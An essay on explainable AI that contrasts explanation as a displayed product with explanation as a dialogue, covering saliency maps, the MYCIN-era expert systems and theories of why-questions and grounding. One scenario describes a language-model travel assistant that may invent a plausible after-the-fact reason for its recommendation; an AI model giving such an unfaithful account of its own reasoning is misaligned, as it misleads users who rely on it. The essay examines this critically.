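# Explanation as a joint activity between user and system, and what this means for saliency maps and feature attributions

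## Two views of what an explanation is

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to give people a useful understanding of what an AI system can do, why it reached a particular result and where it is likely to fail. Engineers worked on the problem in the 1970s, when programs that gave expert advice first had to explain that advice. Interest returned in the 2010s with neural networks, whose calculations are too long and complex for anyone to follow step by step.

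Much of the field's output is pictures and charts that accompany a single decision. Suppose an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to photographs, labels a picture of a dog "Siberian husky". A heat map next to the label shows the same photograph with colour over the areas that counted most towards the result. The colour is on the dog, but the user wanted to know why the dog is a husky and not some other breed, and the map does not show that.

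Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that a saliency map shows a user where the network is looking but not what it does with that part of the image. She printed two heat maps made from the same photograph, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially alike. She also complained that researchers tend to demonstrate their methods with only the map for the correct label, so their readers never see the maps for incorrect ones.

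One reaction is to build a better map, perhaps one that marks only what separates a husky from the nearest competing breed. Another is to let users ask their own questions, because each user may ask something different and a picture fixed in advance probably can't answer them all. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated this with an invented exchange about a program that classifies insects and spiders. The user asks why an image was labelled "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. When the user asks how it got eight, the program highlights the legs it counted. The user then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and learns that the program only sorts arthropods.

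The highlighted picture in the middle of that exchange is similar to a heat map. It works because the user had just asked about the legs. Miller presents the dialogue as idealised, though, and his imaginary program's decisions are easy to explain because they are based on the number of legs, eyes and wings, which people also count. A neural network that works from pixels may have no leg count to report.

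### Product and process

On what one can call the product view, an explanation is a thing that an algorithm computes and an interface displays, and its quality lies in its content. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of this kind behind the early work of the XAI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The system generates and delivers an explanation, and evaluators then check whether it meets accepted criteria such as brevity, whether users find it satisfying, whether they actually understand it and whether their performance improves. Users come in at the end, as people to measure. Hoffman and colleagues call this "spoon feeding".

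On the process view, explaining is a joint activity, something two parties can only do together, each adjusting to the other. It starts from a trigger, the surprise, doubt or need that makes a user want an explanation. The explainer, who may be a person or a system, offers something. The user responds with a further question or a misreading, and the explainer tries again. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on how to specify systems that explain themselves, similarly defines explaining as a social process in which information passes back and forth until it has sufficiently met the need. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) describes the two parties as constructing the explanation together, and contrasts this with the habit in science of treating explanations as products with a fixed form. On this view, the husky map is a one-shot explanation, because it arrives once,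 in a form its designers fixed in advance, and the user cannot ask it further questions.

The English word "explanation" can mean either the process of explaining or its product. The philosopher Wright (2012) observed that turning the verb "explain" into this noun moves attention from the operations to what they produce. The verb is also ambiguous. *Explanatory pragmatism*, a 2022 paper on medical AI, lists three kinds of subject it can take: a fact (the cold explains his sore throat), a theory (germ theory explains infections) or a person (the doctor explains how the vaccine works). "The heat map explains the classification" has the same grammar as the first two, but it is easy to infer from it that somebody has explained something to somebody. Most writers distinguish two senses of explanation, while Miller distinguishes three: the mental work of finding causes and selecting among them,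 the resulting explanation, and the social process of conveying that knowledge to another person.

Few researchers would deny that both senses exist, but they disagree about which one should determine whether an explanation succeeds. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) illustrates the disagreement with a scenario composed from the kinds of interaction that already occur, though it is not evidence for either view. Margaret, who is 72, uses an app that tracks her symptoms and medication. One evening it flags something for her to raise with her doctor. She asks why, and the app lists her fatigue frequency, her average blood pressure over 14 days and a medication adherence score of 61%. The information is accurate, but after reading it twice she puts the phone down and never mentions it to the doctor.

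On the product view, this can still be a good explanation that Margaret failed to understand. On a strict process view, nobody has explained anything to her yet. *Explanatory pragmatism* takes a position in between, holding that an explanation is good if it would help its audience understand under the right circumstances, with the audience attentive and making an effort. An explanation can therefore be good even if a careless reader misses the point, but it fails if it is too difficult for its audience, even if it is correct. The choice of standard affects how researchers can test explanations. They can compare a chart with the model it describes without recruiting anybody, but that comparison won't show whether Margaret would understand the chart. Margaret did get to ask a question, but the app did not try again after its first explanation confused her, and a text box alone does not ensure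 that it will.

Both views appear in current work. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that XAI has increasingly moved from one-shot towards interactive explanations. Mathur and Desai acknowledge that conversational systems exist but find that most evaluations still treat explanations as artifacts that participants react to once, under controlled conditions.

### The claim and its source

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman, Clancey, Emrey and Klein, 2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, is the best-known statement of the process view for AI. Mueller and colleagues argue that a text, diagram or heat map is only a candidate explanation. Whether it explains depends on what the user already knows and believes, on the situation and on what the user is trying to do. Understanding a computer system therefore takes collaboration between user and system, and they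 suggest speaking of "explaining" instead of "explanations".

That claim has two parts, which need different support. The first, that unread material is only a candidate explanation, is close to a decision about how to use the word "explanation". A developer could accept it and still ship heat maps. The second, that people need an exchange in order to understand, is a claim about people, and it could be false or true only for some users and tasks. The first part has spread. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing XAI methods, calls what these methods extract "candidate evidence" and treats the recipient's understanding as a separate, empirical question.

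Some of the support for the second part comes from naturalistic research, which studies how people explain things to one another in ordinary settings rather than in experimental tasks. *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things* (Klein, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), for instance, draws on an archive of 73 cases of explaining, with particular attention to complex systems and technologies. Such research can show what explainers do when nobody has told them what an explanation should look like. It provides much weaker evidence that what they do makes the other person understand, because it has no comparison group in which explainers didn't do those things.

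### What the user sees and what the user learns

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output of a model. In Mathur and Desai's example, software predicts whether a patient will soon be back in hospital. A bar chart shows "prior admissions = +0.78", meaning that the patient's earlier stays raised the predicted risk. A saliency map applies the same idea to images. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, describes it as an importance value for individual pixels, usually drawn as a heat map. Some methods find these values by covering parts of the image to see how the output changes, and others calculate them inside the network.

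Attributions and saliency maps of this kind are local explanations, which concern why the system gave one particular output. A global explanation concerns how the system works in general. Mueller and colleagues observed in their 2019 review that people tend to want global explanations while they are learning to use a system and local ones once they are working with it. Hoffman and Miller's group noted that the distinction is less clear when people explain things to each other, because a general account usually relies on an example and an account of one case usually contains a generalisation. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, report one of the few comparisons of the two, a 2020 master's thesis by Lamia Alam on a simulated diagnosis system. Local justifications improved users' immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations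 affected their final judgements of how well they understood the system.

The user combines all this into a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves that lets them predict what it will do next and where it will fail. Users do much of this through what psychologists call self-explanation, their own effort to make sense of a system from whatever information they have. Experiments on learning have found that prompting people to do this helps them learn. The 2019 review found that most experiments on explanations for AI had shown participants local justifications and left them to work out the rest, usually without acknowledging the burden. Heat maps leave users a lot to work out. They sit at the second of eight levels on a scale of support for self-explanation that Mueller and Veinott's group set out in 2021, just above no explanation. The group judged that surface features do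 not help much by themselves but can be useful alongside examples of the system succeeding and failing. The scale orders kinds of information by the reasoning they support, and its designers do not claim that a higher level always works better.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, regardless of who reads it. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both inputs are correlated with race in her datasets, so a simple rule based on race could reproduce many of the model's predictions. As an explanation, the rule would be unfaithful because it misstates how the model makes those predictions.

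Margaret's explanation was faithful but confused her, and an explanation can also satisfy its reader without being faithful. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a travel assistant built on a language model tells a man named David that it chose a destination because he had mentioned a child and said he liked the outdoors. David is happy with this explanation, but he has no way to know whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. The case is awkward for the process view because the reply is responsive, draws on what David said earlier and satisfies him, but may still misdescribe the system.

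The danger in such cases is overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. The 2019 review uses the older term "complacency" for unquestioned reliance on automation. It quotes a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, which found that people who knew why a decision aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. Satisfaction and trust are therefore poor measures of whether users understand a system.

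### Who wants an explanation

In Zhong's example, an applicant turned down by a bank that scores loan applications by computer wants to know why, whether the decision was fair and what would change it. The loan officer, who operates the system, has to decide whether to follow the score in this case. A developer wants to know whether the model works as intended and, if not, how to repair it. An auditor or regulator must be able to trace how the decision was made, especially when something has gone wrong. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) collected several such lists of people and their needs from earlier papers in *Explainable AI* and remarked that many of the lists were speculative. IBM nevertheless built a demonstration of the idea, with separate screens for the bank's customer, the loan officer and the data scientist.

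The same attribution will be more useful to some of these people than to others. A list of weighted features may show a developer that the model relies on something it should ignore. The applicant may learn that her income counted against her but not what income would have been enough. The auditor has good reason to prefer the product view, because an audit needs a record that stays the same whoever reads it, which a conversation shaped around one person's confusions doesn't readily provide.

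Hoffman and Mueller's group interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. All but two had experience in more than one role, which made the roles hard to separate. Some needed to understand a system well enough to explain it to somebody else. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations, or that they needed better ones than they had. The interviewees also needed access to other people, such as an engineer or vendor they trusted, before they could form a satisfying picture of a system. This fits the process view rather well. But the researchers recruited them through professional contacts, and all had postgraduate degrees, so their answers are weak evidence about what the rejected applicant needs.

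## Expert systems that recited their own rules, 1975 to 1993

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge that its builders collected from specialists. Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on which bacteria were probably causing a serious infection and which drugs to give. It used hundreds of if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism is round and a standard stain classes it as gram-negative, then it is probably *Neisseria*. A number attached to the rule, 0.8 out of a possible 1, indicates how strongly to believe that conclusion.

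MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN team, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule that had prompted the program's current question. The researchers agreed that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added another called HOW. Explanation became a major topic of the team's 1975 journal article.

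### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

The rules were easy to put into English because the team had built them all from about 60 blocks. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) explains that each block had an English template with blanks, which the program filled in with the details of the rule. Nobody had to write an explanation by hand when the team added a new rule.

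MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To find an organism's identity, it tried the rules that could conclude something about identity. The conditions in those rules became smaller goals, which it tried to resolve through further rules or by asking the physician. It recorded this search in a "history tree". The entry for each goal listed the rules MYCIN had tried and, where a rule had failed, the condition that had made it fail.

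In the team's example, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program first states how it has interpreted the word, because "why" alone could mean several things. It then gives its goal, to determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule will conclude with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that often live in the gut.

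Typing WHY again moves one step up the tree, and the program replies that it needs the category to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the tree. If the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, the program cites another rule, but if the question is about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the physician entered the result.

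Physicians could also type questions in ordinary English, which the program matched against a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns. They could ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another, such as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. To explain why it had not reached a conclusion, the program looked up what had blocked the rules that would have led to it.

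In the 1970s, MYCIN's users could ask follow-up questions, which a heat map does not allow. But the content of each answer was fixed. Scott and colleagues reasoned that if the rules adequately show why a program acted, then printing them in English is enough to explain it. On that reasoning, the explanation already exists inside the program, and the user's question only selects which part to print.

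### The question about serum calcium

A group at MIT and Tufts used a similar method in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the useful dose is close to the poisonous one. The program therefore prompted the user for conditions that make a patient more sensitive to the drug, and lowered the dose if the patient had any.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that asked for the patient's blood calcium level. When the user typed "why?", the program replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step in doing so was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply was true but did not explain why calcium matters. High calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can set off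 a dangerous rhythm. A 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues attributes the reply to XPLAIN, Swartout's later system, but Swartout's paper presents it as the older program's reply, an example of what XPLAIN was meant to improve on.

The older program produced its explanations by translating its own code, which was full of bookkeeping. When a user asked how it had checked thyroid function, it listed the items it had added to one internal list and removed from another. It also reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 but never said plainly that it was going to cut the dose. The program also lacked the reasons behind its steps, which Swartout compared to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. The programmers had known why calcium mattered, but the program could calculate the right dose without that knowledge, so they left it out.

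Because these explanations came straight from the code, they always matched what the program did, whereas prewritten text could become wrong if a programmer changed the code and forgot to update the text. But they still left out what a physician would most want to know.

In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask him their questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which its explanation routines could handle. Others wanted a justification. One asked why the dose should fall temporarily, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The routines could not have given that answer. Another user was unsure what "stable" meant in a question about kidney function, since this patient's kidneys were working abnormally but steadily. Swartout did not formally analyze the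 recordings, and he left confusion over terms out of his project, although a user who misreads a question may well enter the wrong data.

He built XPLAIN to supply the missing justifications. Instead of people, a program wrote the advisor and recorded the decisions it made in doing so. It used a map of causes and effects in the heart and general principles of treatment. One principle was to lower the dose when a patient has a finding that can cause the same dangerous condition as too much of the drug. The program searched the map for such findings and found high calcium and low potassium. It added a check for each to the advisor and saved the principle and causal facts behind the checks.

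The saved record made a better answer possible. When a user asks why the system asks for the potassium level, it replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It explains that low potassium and digitalis share an effect on the heart that may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm, and that it will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the user then asks about the calcium level, the system gives a shorter reply that points out the similarity to potassium and leaves out some of the causal links it just gave.

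Adjusting an answer to what the user had already read was a step towards the process view. Swartout had observed that a physician and a human consultant typically have a lively dialogue, in which the physician questions whether the consultant has considered some factor. But XPLAIN treated anything it had printed as understood, so a physician who did not follow its answer about potassium would find the one about calcium even harder to follow.

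### What a rule leaves out

MYCIN had the same gap in its knowledge. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. A physician who asked WHY would see the rule, but MYCIN had no record of the reason behind it, which is that the soil there harbours a fungus whose spores people breathe in. The program also could not explain the order of the two conditions. The rule's author put "has an infection" first because it makes sense to establish that there is an infection before asking what kind it is.

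*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) examines in detail what MYCIN's rules leave out. One rule bars MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline to children under eight but omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Some rules, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, need no such background because they rest on a definition or on common knowledge. In Clancey's view, causal rules like the one about tetracycline are the ones that need more explanation than their own text provides.

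He found a stranger problem in the order of MYCIN's questions. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which reflected only when someone had entered them. A physician who asks why a consultant is pursuing one possibility before another expects a medical reason, such as that it is more common or more urgent. Often the only reason for MYCIN's order was that one rule had been entered before another, so better wording could not have made the explanation useful.

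A program need not contain the reason for every rule. Clancey observed that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or justified them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they had consciously taken. Experts can evidently work with rules whose reasons they have forgotten or never knew. The missing reasons become a problem when someone who does not already accept a rule asks about it.

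Clancey found these gaps in MYCIN's explanations while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected to use MYCIN's explanation facility and was surprised by how little it could do for a student. A practising physician might need only a reminder of a rule, but a student had to understand and remember it.

Unlike MYCIN, GUIDON had a model of its user. It worked backwards through MYCIN's rules from the patient data a student requested and the diagnoses the student proposed, to infer which rules the student was not considering. It also recorded evidence that the student knew a rule separately from evidence that the student had applied it to the current case. Mueller and colleagues point out that this resembled the way a program explains itself from a trace of its reasoning, except that GUIDON was explaining the student's behaviour instead of its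 own.

GUIDON's weakness was that it judged students against MYCIN. Clancey recognised that if MYCIN considered possibilities in an arbitrary order, it was a poor standard for assessing a student's reasoning. His next system, NEOMYCIN, therefore stored its diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts, so that the strategy could be explained and taught.

### What physicians wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, used a questionnaire to ask 146 physicians what they wanted from a computer consultant. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and 61 were faculty or local doctors affiliated with its medical school. The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a system should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2.

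| What the system should do | Rank of 15 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1 | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 2 | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 3 | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 7 | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | 13 | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | 14 | −0.45 |
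| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | 15 | −0.80 |

Later writers have often cited the contrast between first place and fourteenth, but it is easy to read too much into it because the low-ranked statements demanded perfection. A physician who accepts that a system will sometimes be wrong may still care a great deal about how often, and the questionnaire had no statement about ordinary accuracy to compare with explanation. It also didn't ask what sort of explanation physicians wanted, and a printed rule would have satisfied the wording of the top-ranked statement. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that systems should preferably adapt their explanations to the user's needs and background, but the ratings don't establish that the physicians were asking for this.

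The sample was local, and 46% of the physicians had never used a computer, so many were rating something they could only imagine. Teach and Shortliffe warned in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, but wrote in their recommendations that there was no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. Still, the order of the demands was much the same among the non-physicians who filled in the form, and it did not change when participants answered again after the course.

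### Replacing the recap

By the time the survey appeared, the MYCIN team had begun to collect inadequate answers from its own program. Some came from missing medical knowledge of the kind Clancey described. Others arose because MYCIN had, in the words of the team's retrospective, "no sense of dialogue". The program did not use earlier exchanges to interpret a question, so users had to name the organism or culture in full each time. The researchers also found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information the program had about the patient and what earlier exchanges had covered.

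In 1988, Johanna Moore and Swartout named the underlying mistake the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that one can explain a conclusion by replaying the steps that led to it. Mueller and colleagues summarise the objection that a replay may be true but not what the user wanted to know, or the user may not be able to follow it. Moore and Swartout proposed treating explanation as a problem for the program to solve in its own right, with strategies taken from the way people explain things in naturally occurring text. They also wanted the program to have another strategy ready in case the first did not work.

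Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, describe a system of this kind. It starts from a conversational goal, such as getting the user to understand a term or accept a recommendation, and picks a stored strategy for reaching it. While it builds the text, it records in a text plan its goals, the strategies it chose and anything it assumed about the user. It keeps this plan after printing the explanation, as a record of what each part of the text was for.

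Suppose the Digitalis Advisor had worked this way and told a medical student that high calcium increases the heart's "automaticity". The stored plan would include the assumption that the student knew the word. If the student typed "Huh?", the program could find that assumption and define the term or give an example. If the student typed "Why?", the program would have to determine whether the question was about the effect of calcium or the decision to lower the dose, and the plan would show which of these the last sentence was meant to support. MYCIN always treated "why" as a request for the rule and goal behind its current question.

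Moore and Swartout's 1989 examples include an ambiguous follow-up question and an explanation that the user misunderstood. The system could also search its record to avoid repeating an answer when a user asked the same thing twice. *Pointing* (Moore and Swartout, 1990) added an interface that let users point at the part of an explanation they wanted to ask about. The program no longer had to work out which part they meant from typed English, which was hard, but it did need the stored plan, because it could not have determined what the user was pointing at from the finished sentences alone. A related system, described in *Generating Interactive Explanations*, let users interrupt an explanation, dealt with the interruption and then resumed where it had left off.

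Other researchers hoped to avoid misunderstandings by getting the explanation right the first time. In 1980 Jerry Wallis, at Stanford, began a prototype that rated rules and concepts by complexity and chose what to present based on the user's expertise and how much detail the user wanted. This can work well if the program's model of the user is accurate, but Moore and her colleagues doubted that it often would be. They argued that a program able to respond to feedback could recover from a wrong guess and would need a less detailed model. This is a stronger argument for dialogue than the observation that people differ, because even an explainer who adapts to each user will sometimes misjudge one, and can't find out without a reply.

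### Explaining as shared work

Michael Wick and William Thompson separated an explanation from the reasoning behind it more fully than Moore and Swartout did. Their system REX, which they described in 1992, used a second problem solver to reconstruct the argument for the expert system's conclusion in a form that people would find easier to follow. Human experts similarly leave out the dead ends when they write up a case. A reconstructed argument is less faithful, because it may support the right conclusion by steps that the program never took. That may not matter to a user who only needs to decide whether the conclusion is sound, but an engineer looking for the cause of an error would be better served by a list of the rules the program applied.

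Kenneth Ford and colleagues gave the user a larger part in explanation. Their expert system, NUCES, diagnosed heart function from a then-new imaging technique. To collect an expert's knowledge, they drew concept maps, diagrams that link ideas into short statements, and built the system's reasoning from those statements. They then realised the maps could replace the usual explanation facility. Users could browse them and open text and short videos in which the expert discussed heart conditions, or compare clear cases with marginal ones. Ford called this participatory explanation. It relied on users explaining things to themselves, but gave them an expert's organised knowledge to work with.

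In 1994, Patrick Brézillon described explanation as cooperative problem solving, in which the user and the system each need to understand the other's goals. According to Mueller and colleagues (2021), he and Laurent Karsenty held a year later that the purpose of explanation is to improve this joint problem solving. Judged by that purpose, even an accurate description of the program would fall short if the user and system went on to make the same mistakes.

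The most striking result of the period by this kind of standard came from SHERLOCK, a tutoring program for people learning to find faults in electronic circuits. Sherrie Gott reported in 1995 that apprentices with three years' experience who trained on it later outperformed technicians with ten years or more, and that about 25 hours of training was equivalent to four years on the job. She credited the realistic scenarios and the chance to learn by doing. Because the apprentices had practised on whole problems, we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the explanations or from being able to ask for them.

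### Why the work faded

The details Mueller and colleagues give about MYCIN suggest that practical obstacles kept it off the wards, although they report that several researchers of the time thought expert systems failed because users could not understand them. Between 1975 and 1980 there were no patient databases to draw on, so physicians would have had to type in all the data themselves. The clinics and wards had no computer terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes, which was too long. A system that explained itself perfectly would have met the same obstacles. The list of questions MYCIN could not answer is better evidence that reciting rules failed as a way of explaining than its absence from the wards.

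Most of the other systems were research projects that nobody put into practical use either. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the systems' explanations may have helped developers more than the physicians they were meant for. That would fit the history of the WHY command, which began as a debugging tool. Because the systems saw so little practical use, hardly anybody found out how a reactive explainer would perform over months of ordinary work, with users who were busy or only half interested.

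Interest in expert systems fell in the early 1990s, and so did research on explaining them. Mueller and colleagues call the following two decades the "Explainability Winter". The richer explainers had also been laborious to build, even while there was money for it, because people had to write down causes, principles and strategies for each new field. Some researchers applied the methods to programs that reason with probabilities or from past cases, and to simulated agents and tutoring systems, where they often reached the same conclusions as their predecessors in the 1980s.

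## Explaining as conversation: linguistics, philosophy and psychology since 1975

Moore and Swartout took their program's strategies from the way people explain things to each other. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists had been studying the same behaviour for years, mostly without computers in mind, and the process view draws on their theories. Their claims about what someone wants to know when asking "why", what a helpful speaker leaves out, and how two people find out whether one has understood the other are separate, so a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

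### An argument without a listener

Many of these scholars opposed an account that the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. They treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them logically, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs. For example, one can explain why a gas expanded by citing the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure, and adding that this gas was heated under constant pressure. A generalisation that merely happens to be true is not enough. In Hempel's example, every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, but that does not explain why any particular member is.

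For Hempel, such an argument gives understanding because it shows that, given the circumstances and the laws, we should have expected the event. He did not deny that explanations change what people believe, but his account leaves out who asks and who listens because he wanted a concept of explanation that does not depend on individual people, just as a mathematical proof is valid whether or not a student can follow it.

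A well-known counterexample concerns a flagpole. We can deduce the length of its shadow from its height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, and this deduction seems to explain the shadow's length. But we can also deduce the height from the shadow in the same way. This second deduction meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the pole's height.

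### What a "why" question asks for

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to begin with what the questioner is asking. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why he ate the apple rather than the pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Someone else may want to know why he ate it rather than refusing it, and needs to hear about his motives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* adds a third reading, why Adam and not Satan ate the apple, and points out that "because he was hungry" is a good answer on some readings and a bad one on others.

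Like the question about the husky, these are all contrastive questions, of the form "why this rather than that?" If the questioner doesn't state the alternative, the explainer has to work it out from the situation.

Van Fraassen represents a why-question as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the questioner is looking for. Suppose an engineer at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. She may be comparing it with another conductor or with the shape it used to have. She may want to hear about the events that led to the warping or, if she knows those already, about a standing condition such as a strong magnetic field. She may even think the conductor is meant to be warped and want to know what the shape is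 for.

An answer then has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives it claims that P is true, that the alternatives are false, that A is true and that A is relevant in the sense set by R. The questioner also makes assumptions. Someone who asks why Peter rather than Paul has a disease assumes that Paul doesn't have it, and if both have it, the right response is to correct the questioner.

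Van Fraassen judges an answer against the theories and facts that the people involved already accept, considering how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives and how it compares with other possible answers. For example, if we know only that a university admitted women at a lower rate than men, Janet's sex seems to help explain why it rejected her. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so the department is the better answer. Van Fraassen had less confidence in this part of his theory than in his analysis of questions.

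He dealt with the flagpole problem in a short story. A nobleman tells his guest that the shadow on his terrace is long because the tower is tall. A maid later tells the guest that the nobleman built the tower that tall so that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love to a woman he later killed. In her account the shadow seems to explain the height. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics replied that the nobleman's desire for a shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. That seems right, so the story doesn't show that the direction of explanation depends on who is asking.

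### Which true cause to mention

Even when the question is clear, an explainer usually has too many true things to say. A train might not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, followed the legal theorists Hart and Honoré in arguing that people compare the event with what normally happens to pick out a cause. If trains of that weight normally travel safely at that speed, people call the bent rail "the" cause because it made the difference.

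Hilton held that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than", and that the explanation leaves out whatever the actual case shares with the alternative. The United States could not have dropped an atom bomb on Japan in 1945 unless the countries were at war. But if someone asks why it used the bomb rather than conventional weapons, the war doesn't explain the choice, because the countries would have been at war either way. If someone asks why it used the bomb on Japan in 1945 but not on North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies.

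Several things, including the contrast, determine whether an explanation is worth giving. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described four maxims that people expect one another to follow in cooperative conversation. Hilton applied them to explanations of why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, beginning with the answer "because the spaceship was launched in cold weather".

| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | Applied to the Challenger explanation |
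|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say what is true, or probably true | The story behind "cold weather" must be true as well. An early version, in which the launch blew ice onto the shuttle and punctured its skin, was wrong. |
| Quantity | Be informative | A listener who already knows about the cold should hear what it did to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. |
| Relation | Be relevant | The weather will seem beside the point to a listener who does not know that cold makes rubber less flexible. |
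| Manner | Be clear | "O-rings" is a poor choice of word for a listener who does not know that it refers to the seals. |

Whether an explanation satisfies the last three maxims depends on what the listener knows. These maxims can also conflict with the first. "Something about the booster rocket" was very likely to be true but too vague to be useful. As newspaper reports narrowed the explanation down, each more precise version was more informative but also more likely to be wrong.

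Hilton tested the difference between truth and relevance with an example in which a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. The obvious explanation is that the hammer hit it, but if this was a routine factory test, people prefer to say that the glass had a fault. Participants who learned about the test still believed that the watch broke because the hammer hit it, but they found this explanation less informative, less relevant and worse. In another example, a man blames his lung cancer on the factory where he works. When participants learned that he smokes heavily and that lung cancer runs in his family, they did doubt that the explanation was true.

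Hilton and two colleagues therefore divided explaining into two stages. The explainer first finds the most probable cause, then adapts the explanation to the question and the listener. This is a good argument against giving everybody the same explanation, but it doesn't show that explaining requires an exchange. An explainer who guessed correctly what a listener knew and wanted could follow all four maxims without getting a reply.

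### How people find out whether they have been understood

The psychologist Herbert Clark gave the listener's reply a larger role. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) begins with common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people know they share. People add to it through grounding, in which they establish that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for their current purpose.

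In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan use as an example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling just before the last word. They call this the presentation. Barbara replies "have a car?", which gives Alan evidence that she followed the beginning of his question but is not sure about the end. Alan says "yeah", which completes the repair. Barbara then answers "no", which also shows Alan that she has understood the question. Everything from her "have a car?" onwards is part of what they call the acceptance. In their view, Alan had only uttered a question at first, and he succeeded in asking it once Barbara had accepted it.

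If Barbara had said nothing, Alan could not have assumed that she understood. She might not have noticed that he spoke, or she might have missed his words or his meaning. Clark and Brennan argue that people therefore look for positive signs of understanding as well as signs of trouble. Positive signs include a nod, an "uh huh", steady attention, and a reply that fits what the speaker just said. When the exact words matter, people want stronger evidence. In a study of calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

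How much evidence of understanding people need depends on their purpose, and the two sides may disagree about how much is enough. A father teaching his five-year-old a game may keep checking long after the boy is satisfied that he understands.

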